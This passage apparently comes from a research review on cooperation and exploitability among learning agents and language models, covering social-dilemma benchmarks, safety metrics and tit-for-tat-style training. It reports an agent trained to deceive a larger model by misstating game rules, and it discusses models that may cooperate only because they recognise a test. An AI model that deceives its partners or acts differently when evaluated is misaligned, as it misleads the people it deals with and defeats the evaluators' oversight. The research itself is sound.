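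Agents in this setting can be exploited even without deceptive messages. Piche and colleagues studied a related game that has no messages and lets both players see the item values. They hard-coded one agent to leave each item to whoever valued it more. This agent earned 68.3 against an agent that always claimed everything, which earned 141.7. Two agents that claimed everything earned 82.5 each.

### Selfish training and frozen opponents

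Training each agent on its own reward avoids this weakness but destroys cooperation. Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families this way. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they renamed the moves A and B to make the game harder for the models to recognise. Every model at first earned more than the mutual-defection payoff, then gradually fell to it during training. In the two coin-and-item games, the Qwen models rose above the greedy payoff for a while before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

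Piche and colleagues also trained a selfish Qwen-2.5-7B agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, with frozen weights. After about 50 training steps, the small agent began earning more at the large model's expense, and the gap kept widening. It did this partly by misstating the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would assert that scissors beats rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. In one exchange that the researchers examined, it reasoned about the arithmetic but didn't consider that its partner might be lying. The same training also worked against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, after about 150 steps.

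This test is weaker evidence about group return than the cross-play results are. The researchers hadn't trained either frozen model on summed rewards in this game, so the cause may be a general readiness to go along with a partner. A model that accepts that scissors beats rock has also failed to check a fact, which it could do without being especially cooperative. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, and neither could learn from one game to the next, while the small agent practised against the same opponent throughout. The GPT-OSS-120B result comes from three seeds and the GPT-5 nano result from one. Both models date from 2025, and the experiment doesn't establish that the same trick would work on stronger models, or on these models with more time to reason.

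### Selfish agents in larger groups

Earlier work with small neural networks had already found the difference between self-play and play with strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* reports results for three kinds of agent, each trained in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version that shared rewards. In the suite's versions of Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, two of the prosocial agents did about as well as their selfish counterparts in self-play, but scored closer to random play when strangers joined. They had learned only to cooperate, which left them "exploitable by defectors at test time". The strangers usually earned more beside prosocial agents than beside selfish ones. Exploitation explains only some of the prosocial agents' poor results, because in some games the shared reward had kept them from learning the task at all.

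*SocialJax* put cooperators from groups trained on a common reward in the same game as defectors from groups trained on individual rewards. It varied the proportions of the two and averaged their returns over 30 episodes. It plotted the results as Schelling diagrams, in which the horizontal axis gives the number of other players who cooperate. One line shows what a player earns by cooperating, and a second line shows what it earns by defecting.

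In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the diagram's horizontal axis has only two positions: a defecting partner on the left and a cooperating partner on the right. From left to right, the payoff for cooperating rises from 0 to 3, and the payoff for defecting rises from 1 to 5. A defection line above the cooperation line on the left indicates fear, because defecting earns more when few others cooperate. A defection line above it on the right indicates greed, because defecting earns more when most others cooperate.

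In three of the nine SocialJax games, the main motive for defecting is greed, so a lone selfish agent benefits from the others' cooperation. In Clean Up, the suite's version of the river-cleaning game, apples grow once at least three agents are cleaning, and a defector can then spend its time harvesting. In Coop Mining, players can dig iron alone for 1 point or dig gold together for 8 points each. Cooperators tend to ignore the iron, so a defector collects more of it. The third game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which four players collect tokens on a map, and the tokens determine their moves.

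In the other six games, which show fear, a lone defector does worse than it would by cooperating, but it can still do great damage. In the open version of the apple field, one selfish agent severely cuts everyone else's return because it takes the last apple in a patch. The agents trained on a common reward have learned to leave apples alone, and they keep doing so while the defector strips the field. Another version divides the apples between two rooms. Comparable harm there takes more than one defector, because a lone defector that has emptied one room has to find its way into the other.

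These diagrams may understate how much a determined exploiter could gain, because the defectors had trained among other selfish agents and never against cooperators. The coin game is one of the six games that show fear, yet an agent trained against a partner that takes only its own colour should be able to earn more by collecting both colours, since the penalty falls on the partner.

Shared rewards can also create roles that earn no reward once the sharing stops. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), agents passed part of their reward to one another, and one agent learned to clean full-time. It harvested no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others picked. If the other agents belonged to different principals and kept their apples, it would receive nothing for the same work.

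### Second-order dilemmas

Cooperators can also lose out to other cooperators. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a ten-agent game. A contributor gives up 1 point and adds 3 to a common pot, which the game divides equally among everyone taking part. A defector takes a share without contributing. An agent can also stay out and receive 1 point for certain. If all ten contribute, each nets 2 points. But a contributor gets back only 0.3 points of the 3 it adds, so defecting earns more, and once most agents defect, staying out earns the most. Among selfish agents trained on this game, cooperation rose and fell repeatedly.

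They then added punishers, who contribute and also pay 0.35 to fine a defector 2 points. Fines make defecting less attractive, and every contributor benefits from that, including those who never pay to fine anyone. This is a second-order social dilemma: each agent prefers to leave the policing to somebody else. Dong and colleagues proved that an agent's incentive to punish, compared with merely contributing, is

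−k · Σⱼ θⱼ,

where k is the cost of a fine and θⱼ is the probability that agent *j* defects, summed over the other agents. With three certain defectors in the group, a punisher pays 1.05 points more than an ordinary contributor, which exceeds the cost of contributing. Learning therefore turns punishers into ordinary contributors, and the defectors come back.

Cooperation could last if punishers also fined contributors who didn't punish, but this depended on the initial mix of strategies. Only one of the three runs shown reached lasting cooperation. Dong and colleagues widened the range of initial mixes that succeeded by pushing agents that behave alike in the game to also punish alike, a tendency sociologists call homophily. In the river-cleaning game, this eventually stopped the level of cooperation from oscillating.

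These experiments show that generous behaviour can fail to survive among self-interested learners even when it benefits the whole group. They don't show what group-return training does, because the agents maximised their own rewards. Payments for cooperation have a similar weakness. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a master's thesis, describes agents that pay others to do costly work and stop paying once the workers' habits have settled. Letting agents refuse payments prevented this exploitation but usually ended the cooperation too.

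### Where the effect is weak or absent

In games like the Stag Hunt, a partner that can learn has no reason to exploit a cooperator. In other games, training selfish agents instead of exploitable ones gives worse results. Only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play in Melting Pot's version of the river-cleaning game. Selfish agents grouped together have nobody to exploit, because none of them cleans the river.

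An agent that always cooperates in self-play will not necessarily cooperate with every partner. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), four language models played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. The three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with one another. Against an 8-billion-parameter model that usually defected, they defected too, and both sides earned close to the mutual-defection payoff. An unconditional cooperator would have had the same self-play scores as the larger models, so only cross-play showed that they could stop cooperating.

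Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found much less flexibility in five production models from different companies. In the game they used, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a set probability. Four of the models contributed roughly 20 units, an equal share of the 120, at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing achieved nothing.

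Huynh and colleagues then grouped each model with five scripted partners that never contributed. The pool couldn't reach its target, so the best response was to keep everything, but no model did so consistently. An agent that contributed its full 20 units would have halved the amount it could expect to keep.

Whether such agents lose out over time depends on whom they meet. In any one group, the player who contributes least earns the most, unless the catastrophe is certain. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six that formed a single group and copied its higher earners, the model that contributed least took over and the group reached its target less often. In a population of thirty that formed groups at random, the model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk.

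## How can resistance to exploitation be defined and measured?

Researchers can test whether a partner has exploited an agent by comparing the agent's return with a benchmark. One benchmark is what the agent would get if both sides defected. Another is its security value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the partner does. Some researchers instead ask whether the partner benefits from being selfish. An agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails under all these definitions. In other games the definitions give different results, so an agent can pass a test based on one and fail a test based on another.

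### Competing definitions

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, use mutual defection as the benchmark. Write J₁(X, Y) for the return of an agent that follows policy X while its partner follows Y, and D for the defecting policy. Their measure is

Safety(X) = J₁(X, D) − J₁(D, D).

A negative value is how much an agent loses by using X against a defector instead of defecting too. In Trust-and-Split, for example, the agents that Piche and colleagues trained on summed rewards have a Safety of 17.5 − 27.5, or −10 points a round.

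With the security value as the benchmark, the measure is the agent's worst shortfall:

v₁ − (minimum over π₂ of J₁(π₁, π₂)).

The minimum covers every possible partner, including partners that hurt themselves to hurt the agent. In ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both benchmarks are 10 points.

In Chicken, the mutual-defection payoff and the security value differ. Mutual defection is the crash, which gives each driver −10, while the security value is −1, the worst a driver can get by swerving. A driver who always swerves therefore has a Safety of −1 − (−10), or +9, and never falls below the security value. By both measures this driver is perfectly safe, although a partner that learns will drive straight every time.

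In *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019) define resistance by the partner's incentives. They use the concept of a learning equilibrium, a set of learning algorithms such that, after enough rounds, no player can raise its own average return by switching to another algorithm. They aim for a learning equilibrium in which the players cooperate. Morri and colleagues describe the goal as cooperation that selfish agents cannot profitably exploit.

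Such an equilibrium needs enough retaliation to make defecting unprofitable. Suppose a player gets V_c in each round of cooperation, V_d in a round where it defects on cooperators, and V_r in a round where the others hold its return as low as they can. Defecting once and then facing K rounds of retaliation brings V_d + K·V_r. Cooperating throughout brings (K + 1)·V_c. Defecting therefore gains nothing if

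K ≥ (V_d − V_c) / (V_c − V_r).

With the usual payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 5 − 3 = 2 over mutual cooperation, and each round of mutual defection that follows loses that player 3 − 1 = 2. One round of retaliation is therefore enough to cancel the gain. If the temptation payoff were 7 instead of 5, it would take two rounds.

Jacq and colleagues built an agent on this rule and paired it with two standard kinds of selfish learner. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken, selfish play earned less than cooperation once the retaliation took effect. Their proof covers symmetric games in which every player sees all actions and rewards. It also requires that the cooperators can tell one another when they are experimenting and that only one player at a time turns selfish. Agents acting for rival principals would rarely meet all these conditions.

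The habitual swerver does fail the foolproof condition, because a partner gains 1 point a round by driving straight at it. According to the formula, one round of driving straight in reply would cancel that gain, but both drivers lose 10 points in that round if the partner drives straight again. The condition also doesn't limit an agent's losses to a partner that keeps defecting without gaining from it. A principal who worries about badly designed partners as well as clever ones needs a bound on those losses too.

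### Why the zero-sum measure does not carry over

Game theorists have a measure called exploitability, which works well in poker and other two-player zero-sum games. It is how far a strategy's average payoff against the opponent's best response falls below the value of the game, which is what a player gets on average when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. A player who always plays rock loses 1 point a round to an opponent who always plays paper, so the strategy's exploitability is 1. Choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

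This works because one player's gain is the other's loss, so the opponent that earns the most for itself also does the most damage. In a mixed-motive game, these can be two different partners. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, the partner that does the most damage defects every round, which leaves tit-for-tat with 9 points and the partner with 14. The partner that earns the most cooperates until the last round, then defects, and finishes with 32.

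Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has the same value, so researchers can measure how far a strategy falls short of it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, however, each player gets 3 points a round in some equilibria and 1 in others. Tewolde and colleagues therefore argue that in games like this, researchers can measure an agent's performance only relative to a population of other agents.

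One could still apply the zero-sum formula by replacing the game's value with the security value. Always-defect would then get a perfect score of 0 and tit-for-tat a score of 1, so selecting agents by this score would favor the one that never cooperates.

### A scorecard for ten rounds

A useful score has to combine several pairings. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, want agents that cooperate with pure cooperators, avoid exploitation by pure defectors, and give all other partners a reason to cooperate. The Safety measure covers the pure defectors. Two companion measures cover the rest:

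SelfMatch(X) = J₁(X, X)

IncentC(X) = J₂(X, C) − J₂(X, D)

Here C is the unconditional cooperator and J₂ is the partner's return. SelfMatch is what the agent earns with a copy of itself. IncentC is how much more a partner earns by always cooperating with the agent than by always defecting against it. In *Towards AI that can solve social dilemmas* (2018), Peysakhovich and Lerer returned to the question of how to measure a strategy's success.

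The following results are for the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The fourth column is the agent's return against a partner that has learned its best response by practising against the agent.

| Agent | Joint return in self-play | Own return against a defector | Own return against a learned best response | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 60 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Tit-for-tat | 60 | 9 | 27 | +16 |
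| Always-defect | 20 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

SelfMatch is half the joint return, and Safety is the return against a defector minus 10.

Tit-for-tat gets 27 against the practised partner because that partner's strategy is fitted to the length of the game. It cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate.

Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat have the same joint return in self-play, so a designer needs the other columns to choose which one to deploy with unfamiliar partners. Judged only by return against a defector, always-defect would beat tit-for-tat by one point, but it earns 17 points less than tit-for-tat against partners that learn.

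Evaluations should still include joint return, because without it an extortionate agent can win. Suppose an agent defects for six rounds and then cooperates for the last four, but only while its partner has cooperated in every earlier round. A partner that always defects gets 10, while one that cooperates until the last round and then defects gets 14, so a learning partner will do the latter. The extortionate agent then gets 39. It also gets 10 against a defector, and its IncentC is +2. It beats tit-for-tat on every measure that involves a selfish or learning partner except IncentC. But two copies of it defect against each other for the whole game, and their joint return is 20.

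### Choosing the test partners

Each of these numbers depends on the partners the tester supplies. Scripted partners are the easiest to supply, and for simple scripts the tester can calculate exactly what the agent should do. Huynh and colleagues did this in their catastrophe game, where six players had to fill a common pool over ten rounds. Besides the partners that never contributed, they scripted partners that always contributed the maximum, always contributed a fair share, or copied the group's average. They found the best response to each by checking every possible sequence of ten contributions. When the partners always contribute the maximum, the pool reaches its target without the agent, so anything the agent contributes is wasted.

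A scripted partner reveals only the weakness it was written to test. Suppose an agent defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. Against always-defect it earns 8 points in ten rounds, 1 less than tit-for-tat. Its SelfMatch is 30, its Safety is −2 and its IncentC is +12, all of which look healthy. But a partner that learns will defect every other round and again at the end, earning 42 points to the agent's 12. Tit-for-tat would have earned 27 against a partner that learns.

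Held-out populations are a broader test. The tester trains a collection of partners, keeps them from the agent's designers, and uses them only for scoring. Agapiou and colleagues argue that without such a test, researchers may mistake agents' overfitting to one another's behaviour for progress. Held-out partners show how an agent handles unfamiliar behaviour, but they can't adapt to its particular flaws, so a population without an alternating defector would not reveal the flaw just described.

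A newly trained best response does adjust to the agent being tested. The tester freezes the agent, trains a fresh selfish learner against it, and records what both earn. Piche and colleagues used this method when they trained a small model to deceive a much larger frozen one. Morri and colleagues also froze their finished agent and trained new learners against it. Learners that would otherwise have settled on uncooperative behaviour became cooperative. This is evidence, though not proof, that the agent meets the foolproof condition. The learners were free to find a way of exploiting it, but a better learner might find a weakness they missed. Repeating the training with other algorithms and more practice strengthens the evidence, but each repetition requires a full training run.

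### Adversaries that have to be rational

One might hope to find weaknesses faster by training the partner to minimise the agent's return. That is standard practice in zero-sum games. In other games it produces sabotage, as Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, show with small payoff tables. In this one, with the moves renamed, the agent chooses the row and the adversary chooses the column:

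| | Left | Right | Wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

An adversary whose only goal is to lower the agent's payoff will play Wreck. The agent then gets −1 whatever it does, so neither the agent nor the tester learns anything. Measuring against the security value, the highest payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever its partner does, has the same problem. If any partner can ruin the game, the security value is the payoff from a ruined game, and every agent meets that standard.

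Lauffer and colleagues therefore add the condition that the adversary may hurt the agent as much as it can, but only with a policy that is a best response to some policy the agent might have played. Wreck is never a best response, since Left always gives the adversary more points. Left is the best response to Top, and Right is the best response to Bottom, so those two remain. The agent can now protect itself by playing Top a quarter of the time, which earns it 1.5 points on average against either. In a two-player zero-sum game the condition changes nothing, because the most damaging reply to an agent is already the adversary's best response.

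A learning algorithm can't easily check this condition directly. The researchers' method, Rational Policy Gradient, gives the adversary a separate training partner called a manipulator. The adversary practises with the manipulator and tries only to maximise its own reward. The manipulator adjusts its play so that the adversary learns behaviour that makes the agent under test do badly. The researchers then discard the manipulator and keep the adversary.

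They tried this in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and a single score. An agent trained in self-play scored 240 with its usual partner and 4.6 with the adversary. It had come to rely on both cooks circling the kitchen clockwise, but the adversary went counterclockwise, a sensible habit that would work with a cook who shared it. An unconstrained search produces cruder strategies. In related experiments in the same kitchen, agents trained to score badly with outsiders stood in front of the plate dispenser.

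The result also depends on what the adversary aims for. In another game, two players earn a reward when they meet with coins of the same colour. An agent trained in self-play earned an average return of 0.98, but an unconstrained adversary cut this to zero, as it did for every agent tested. A rational adversary that tried to minimise the agent's return cut it only to 0.96, while one that tried to maximise the agent's regret cut it to 0.16. Regret is the gap between what the agent earns with the adversary and what a different agent could earn with the same adversary, so it counts only losses that the agent could have avoided.

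Both games reward the players jointly, so the adversary lost whenever the agent did. These scores therefore measure how badly an agent copes with unfamiliar conventions. Rational Policy Gradient would need testing in richer mixed-motive games before it could be used to measure exploitation. It is also slower than ordinary adversarial training, and Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that it always produces rational adversaries.

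Another limit of the rationality condition is that in Chicken, it allows an adversary that never gives way, because driving straight is the best response to a driver who swerves. In the experiment, the adversary always drove straight and the agent learned to always swerve, with or without the condition.

### What existing tests score

In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, DeepMind researchers and others asked for agents that cooperate while remaining "not too exploitable by antisocial others". *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Entrants trained groups of agents for four video games with 7 to 16 players, including the river-cleaning game and a Prisoner's Dilemma played on a map. The organisers then mixed these agents with strangers in 51 held-out scenarios. They had built the strangers by training networks to carry out particular behaviours and using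 short scripts to combine them. One stranger cleaned the river only while others were cleaning.

In some scenarios the entrant's agents were in the majority, which tested whether they kept cooperating when a few newcomers joined. In others they were the minority and had to adapt to the other agents. The score was the average return of the entrant's own agents, scaled so that 1.0 matched the best of the organisers' baselines. Of the 23 teams in the final round, 8 scored above 1.0. Some of those 8 used hand-written rules instead of learned behaviour.

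This score matches the principal's objective when one agent joins a group of strangers. When most of the players are copies of one agent, the score is closer to group return, and averaging hides any copy that gains at the others' expense. In either case, a low score could mean that strangers exploited the agents, that the agents never learned to cooperate, or that they played the game badly. The organisers limited the gains from exploiting strangers by choosing scenarios in which an agent could pursue its goals while raising the group's total return.

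The Concordia contest applied a similar design to language models in 2024. Its organisers wanted to measure cooperative intelligence. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* (2024) page defines this as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many settings and partners. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Each team wrote the program around the language model, including its memory and planning steps, but all teams had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Their agents haggled over fruit, organised strikes, arranged to meet friends in pubs, negotiated a defensive alliance between villages, and took part in a reality show made up of small social dilemmas.

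Across the contest's 14 held-out scenarios, the 25 teams' agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The lowest-scoring agents were typically weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which is the skill the contest tested that is closest to resisting exploitation.

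Even so, the contest mainly aimed to increase cooperation. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent did well only by finding mutual gains, and included uncooperative partners in only some of them. They ranked the entrants with Elo, a rating system designed for zero-sum games such as chess, though the same three agents ranked highest under several other methods. Many entrants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, so overfitting may explain part of the poor average. The scores also come from one small 2024 model, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

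CoopEval, a benchmark from Tewolde and colleagues, tests which rules of interaction lead selfish agents to cooperate. The researchers told each of the six models to maximise its own points, ran every match-up three times, and recorded more than 50,000 decisions. They then changed the rules by repeating the game, letting players see a stranger's past behaviour, offering a mediator that plays on behalf of whoever signs up, or allowing binding payments between players. They scaled the payoffs so that everyone gets 0 if all defect and 1 if all cooperate.

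| Rules | Average payoff, all models equally common | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The selection column comes from a thousand-step simulation in which higher-earning models become more common, as they would if users switched to the models that worked best. Both columns are averages over all the players, so they suit the group objective. A marketplace designer can use them to decide which rules to adopt.

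CoopEval's scores for single models are closer to the principal's objective and show signs of exploitation. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14. No group can earn more in total than it would by cooperating fully, so the excess came from other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, with a wide margin of error, and Tewolde and colleagues call it "overly nice" at times. Its score rose to 0.80 after selection because the models that sometimes defected had become rare. The selection score can therefore make an exploitable agent look better than it is, because few exploiters remain in the population.

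The benchmark also records how often each model cooperates after seeing its partner's previous move, which is the most direct check on conditional cooperation. When players met strangers with a visible record, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against those who had just defected. But they also cooperated less with strangers who had just cooperated than with strangers who had no record. The models therefore lacked part of reciprocity, which requires returning cooperation as well as withdrawing it from defectors.

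None of these tests trains a new partner against each finished agent, so an agent that tolerates every second defection could pass all of them if no other player alternated between cooperating and defecting. None separately scores how often disastrous outcomes occur.

### Whether the tests measure cooperation at all

Cecilia Elena Tilli, who directs research and grants at the Cooperative AI Foundation, the organisation behind the Concordia contest, doubts that more experiments of this kind will show how advanced agents behave. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, she points out that the wording of a game can change a language model's behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. The Prisoner's Dilemma also probably appears many times in models' training data, and their behaviour in that game may not carry over to a negotiation about cloud computing.

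Huynh and colleagues tested the effect of prompt wording. Their original prompt called the pool a climate account, told the players that the group "must" reach its target, and never stated a player's own goal. Neutral wording made little difference to contributions that could achieve nothing, but adding that only the player's own final payoff mattered reduced them for most models. Some of what looked like exploitable generosity was therefore a guess about what the user wanted. A user who states the goal clearly may get an agent that is harder to exploit, so a fair test should state the goal too.

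Tilli also warns that an agent may appear cooperative because it is bad at pursuing its goal. An agent that fails to notice it could gain by defecting will pass a cooperation test, but a more capable successor may not. In CoopEval, for example, the old model GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was better whatever the others did, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". In the catastrophe game, several models correctly ranked the payoffs of contributing and holding back but went on contributing the same amount. Asking an agent which action has the higher payoff, as Huynh and colleagues did, distinguishes agents that don't understand the incentives from agents that understand them but don't act on them.

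This objection is weaker for newer models. In CoopEval, the explanations generated by models that cooperated under the altered rules mostly cited self-interest, and these models defected when cooperating didn't serve their interest. The explanations may not reflect why the models cooperated, but they are consistent with the behaviour.

A harder problem is that a model may cooperate because it recognises that it is being tested, then behave differently when real money is at stake. Tilli thinks the risk is especially high in simulated dilemmas, which look nothing like the work agents usually do. Better test partners don't remove this risk, because a newly trained best response still plays the agent in the same artificial game.

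Tilli proposes studying separate properties of agents, each through many different tasks, at least some of which would be easier to disguise as ordinary work. One property is exploitability, which she defines by how easily others can exploit the agent and by whether it protects itself or penalizes those who try. Others include how well an agent judges whom to trust, whether it keeps commitments, and whether it can use threats. Researchers would then have to find out how each property affects interactions between agents, and could test their predictions in simulated dilemmas. Tilli doesn't assume that low exploitability is good. She expects some of the most worrying behaviour between agents to appear only once they pursue goals more consistently and become harder to exploit.

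## Which training methods produce cooperation that resists exploitation?

Researchers have two main ways of training an agent that cooperates without being easy to exploit. In one, they train a cooperative policy and a punishment policy and give the agent a rule for switching between them. In the other, called opponent shaping, the learning update accounts for how the partner will react, so reciprocity can emerge without anyone programming it. Both approaches have produced agents that play much like tit-for-tat, but they need different information about the partner, which a rival principal might not supply.

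### Two policies and a switch

Clifton's 2020 agenda sets out a general scheme that covers several of the switching methods. It has four parts:

- The principals agree on a welfare function, *w*, such as the sum of returns.
- The cooperative policies are the pair that maximises *w*.
- A switching rule takes everything the agent has observed so far and returns either "stay" or "switch".
- The punishment policy is what the agent plays after a switch, either for a while or for good.

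If *w* is the sum of returns, the cooperative policy is the same one that group-return training produces, and an agent that uses it alone can be exploited. The switching rule and the punishment policy protect the agent. In tit-for-tat, the agent switches to punishment whenever its partner has just defected, and it punishes by defecting for one round. In a video game, no single move counts as defecting, so the designer has to decide what evidence should trigger the switch.

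Lerer and Peysakhovich use the partner's actions. Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, starts with two rounds of self-play. Agents trained on their own rewards supply the punishment policy, and agents trained on the sum of both rewards supply the cooperative one. During play, the agent compares each of its partner's actions with the action the cooperative policy would have chosen. If they differ, it simulates the game forward from both, with both players cooperating afterwards, and estimates the partner's gain:

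d = Q₂(s, actual action) − Q₂(s, cooperative action).

Here Q₂ is the partner's expected return from taking the given action in state *s*. The agent adds these gains to a running debit. Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent plays the punishment policy for just long enough to reduce the partner's return by more than α times the debit, where α is greater than 1. It then clears the debit and cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

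In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one round of punishment cancels the 2 points a partner gains by defecting. If α is 1.5, the punishment has to take away more than 1.5 times that gain, or 3 points, so it lasts two rounds. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that if punishment can make the partner lose enough, and the agent's estimates are exact, even an all-knowing partner does best by cooperating whenever the agent does.

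They tested the method in the coin game, where cooperating means taking only coins of one's own colour. When two of their agents played each other, they averaged 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two selfish agents. Against a selfish partner, their agent earned 16 points less than a selfish agent would have, while an unconditional cooperator earned 58 less. A partner earned 33 points more by cooperating with their agent than by defecting against it.

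Lerer and Peysakhovich also built a grim trigger agent, which defected permanently as soon as its partner took an action its own cooperative policy would not have chosen. Two of these agents playing together averaged 2 points, no better than selfish agents, because a partner can depart from a particular policy in many harmless ways. Measuring the partner's gain avoids this problem, since a harmless departure gains the partner nothing on average and so adds nothing to the debit.

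They also trained a new selfish learner against each type of agent in the coin game. It learned to exploit the unconditional cooperator but to cooperate with approximate Markov tit-for-tat, and in that pairing both players earned more than two selfish agents would. An attempt to repeat this in a modified version of the video game Pong failed because training was unstable.

### Judging a partner by results

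An agent can't always see what its partner does, and simulating the consequences of every action is expensive. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore designed a rule that uses only the agent's own rewards, which they call consequentialist conditional cooperation. The agent cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold

T = (1 − α)·ρ_CC + α·ρ_CD,

and plays the selfish policy otherwise. Here ρ_CC is its average reward when both players cooperate, ρ_CD is its average when it cooperates with a defector, and α, now a number between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two averages are 3 and 0, so an α of 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7.

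Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run guarantees for games in which average rewards don't depend on the starting state. If the partner cooperates, both players earn the average reward from mutual cooperation. A partner that keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold earns no more than it would from mutual defection.

A careful partner can still exploit the agent despite these guarantees. Suppose a partner cooperates for ten rounds, defects in the eleventh, and repeats this pattern. The agent's average never falls below 2.72, so it keeps cooperating, and the partner earns 3.18 points a round instead of 3. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, a partner can also defect twelve times in a row before the agent responds. A stricter threshold would reduce both problems, but in a game with random rewards it would also make the agent punish partners that had done nothing wrong.

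Peysakhovich and Lerer tried the method in a game where two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Fish start out young on one side, worth 1 point, and mature as they swim to the other, where they are worth 3. Cooperating means leaving the young fish for the partner. The agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped cooperating with defectors.

They then compared their two methods in a version of Pong where the player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2. In a riskier version, the other player loses 20 points with probability one tenth and nothing otherwise, so the average loss is still 2. The last two columns below give the Safety measure, with its sign reversed, and IncentC.

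| Game | Agent judges by | Own return in self-play | Loss to a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Own rewards | 0 | 4.6 | +3.3 |
| Ordinary | Partner's actions | −1.6 | 5.2 | +2.6 |
| Risky | Own rewards | −0.2 | 12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky | Partner's actions | −3.6 | 3.1 | +2.5 |

In the ordinary game, the method that needed less computation did as well as the one that needed more. In the risky game, an agent that judged by its own rewards could go a long time without being hurt, so it kept cooperating with defectors, who gained by exploiting it. An agent that judged by actions could respond before the damage arrived, but it did worse in self-play. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that a good agent must combine evidence from rewards and actions. They also note that their guarantees cover selfish partners but not partners that set out to destroy value.

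### Testing how the partner learns

Both of these methods fix an agent's policies before it meets its partner. If agents keep learning after deployment, a partner's behaviour on one day may be a poor guide to what it is learning to do. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché therefore treat the choice of learning algorithm as a game between the principals. Each principal submits an algorithm and receives the average reward that its agent earns while learning. They seek a pair of algorithms that maximises a welfare function and ensures that neither principal can gain by switching to another algorithm.

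The learning tit-for-tat algorithm trains a cooperative network to maximise the sum of both rewards and a punishment network to minimise the partner's reward. It also keeps two models of the partner. The first represents a partner that is learning to maximise the sum, with an unknown amount of random exploration. The second is a flexible network fitted to the partner's past actions. If the second predicts the partner's actions clearly better than the first, the agent treats the partner as not learning to cooperate and punishes it for one episode.

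A setting called *q* determines how much evidence the agent needs before it punishes. Clifton and Riché tested several values in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation yields a reward of −1 per round and mutual defection −2. They also built an exploiter that simulates the agent's test and defects only when the simulation predicts it will pass. The table gives average rewards over 4,000 rounds, with standard errors of up to 0.1.

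| Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (*q* = 0.95) | Patient | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Quick to punish (*q* = 0.55) | Quick to punish | −1.28 | −1.20 |
| Patient | Exploiter expecting a patient agent | −1.41 | −0.98 |
| Quick to punish | Exploiter expecting a patient agent | −0.91 | −1.81 |

Patient agents do better with each other but lose more to an exploiter. With more time, learning tit-for-tat reached mutual cooperation against every exploiter in the experiment. But against an ordinary selfish learner, it kept punishing its opponent and earned little.

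### Learning both policies from one reward

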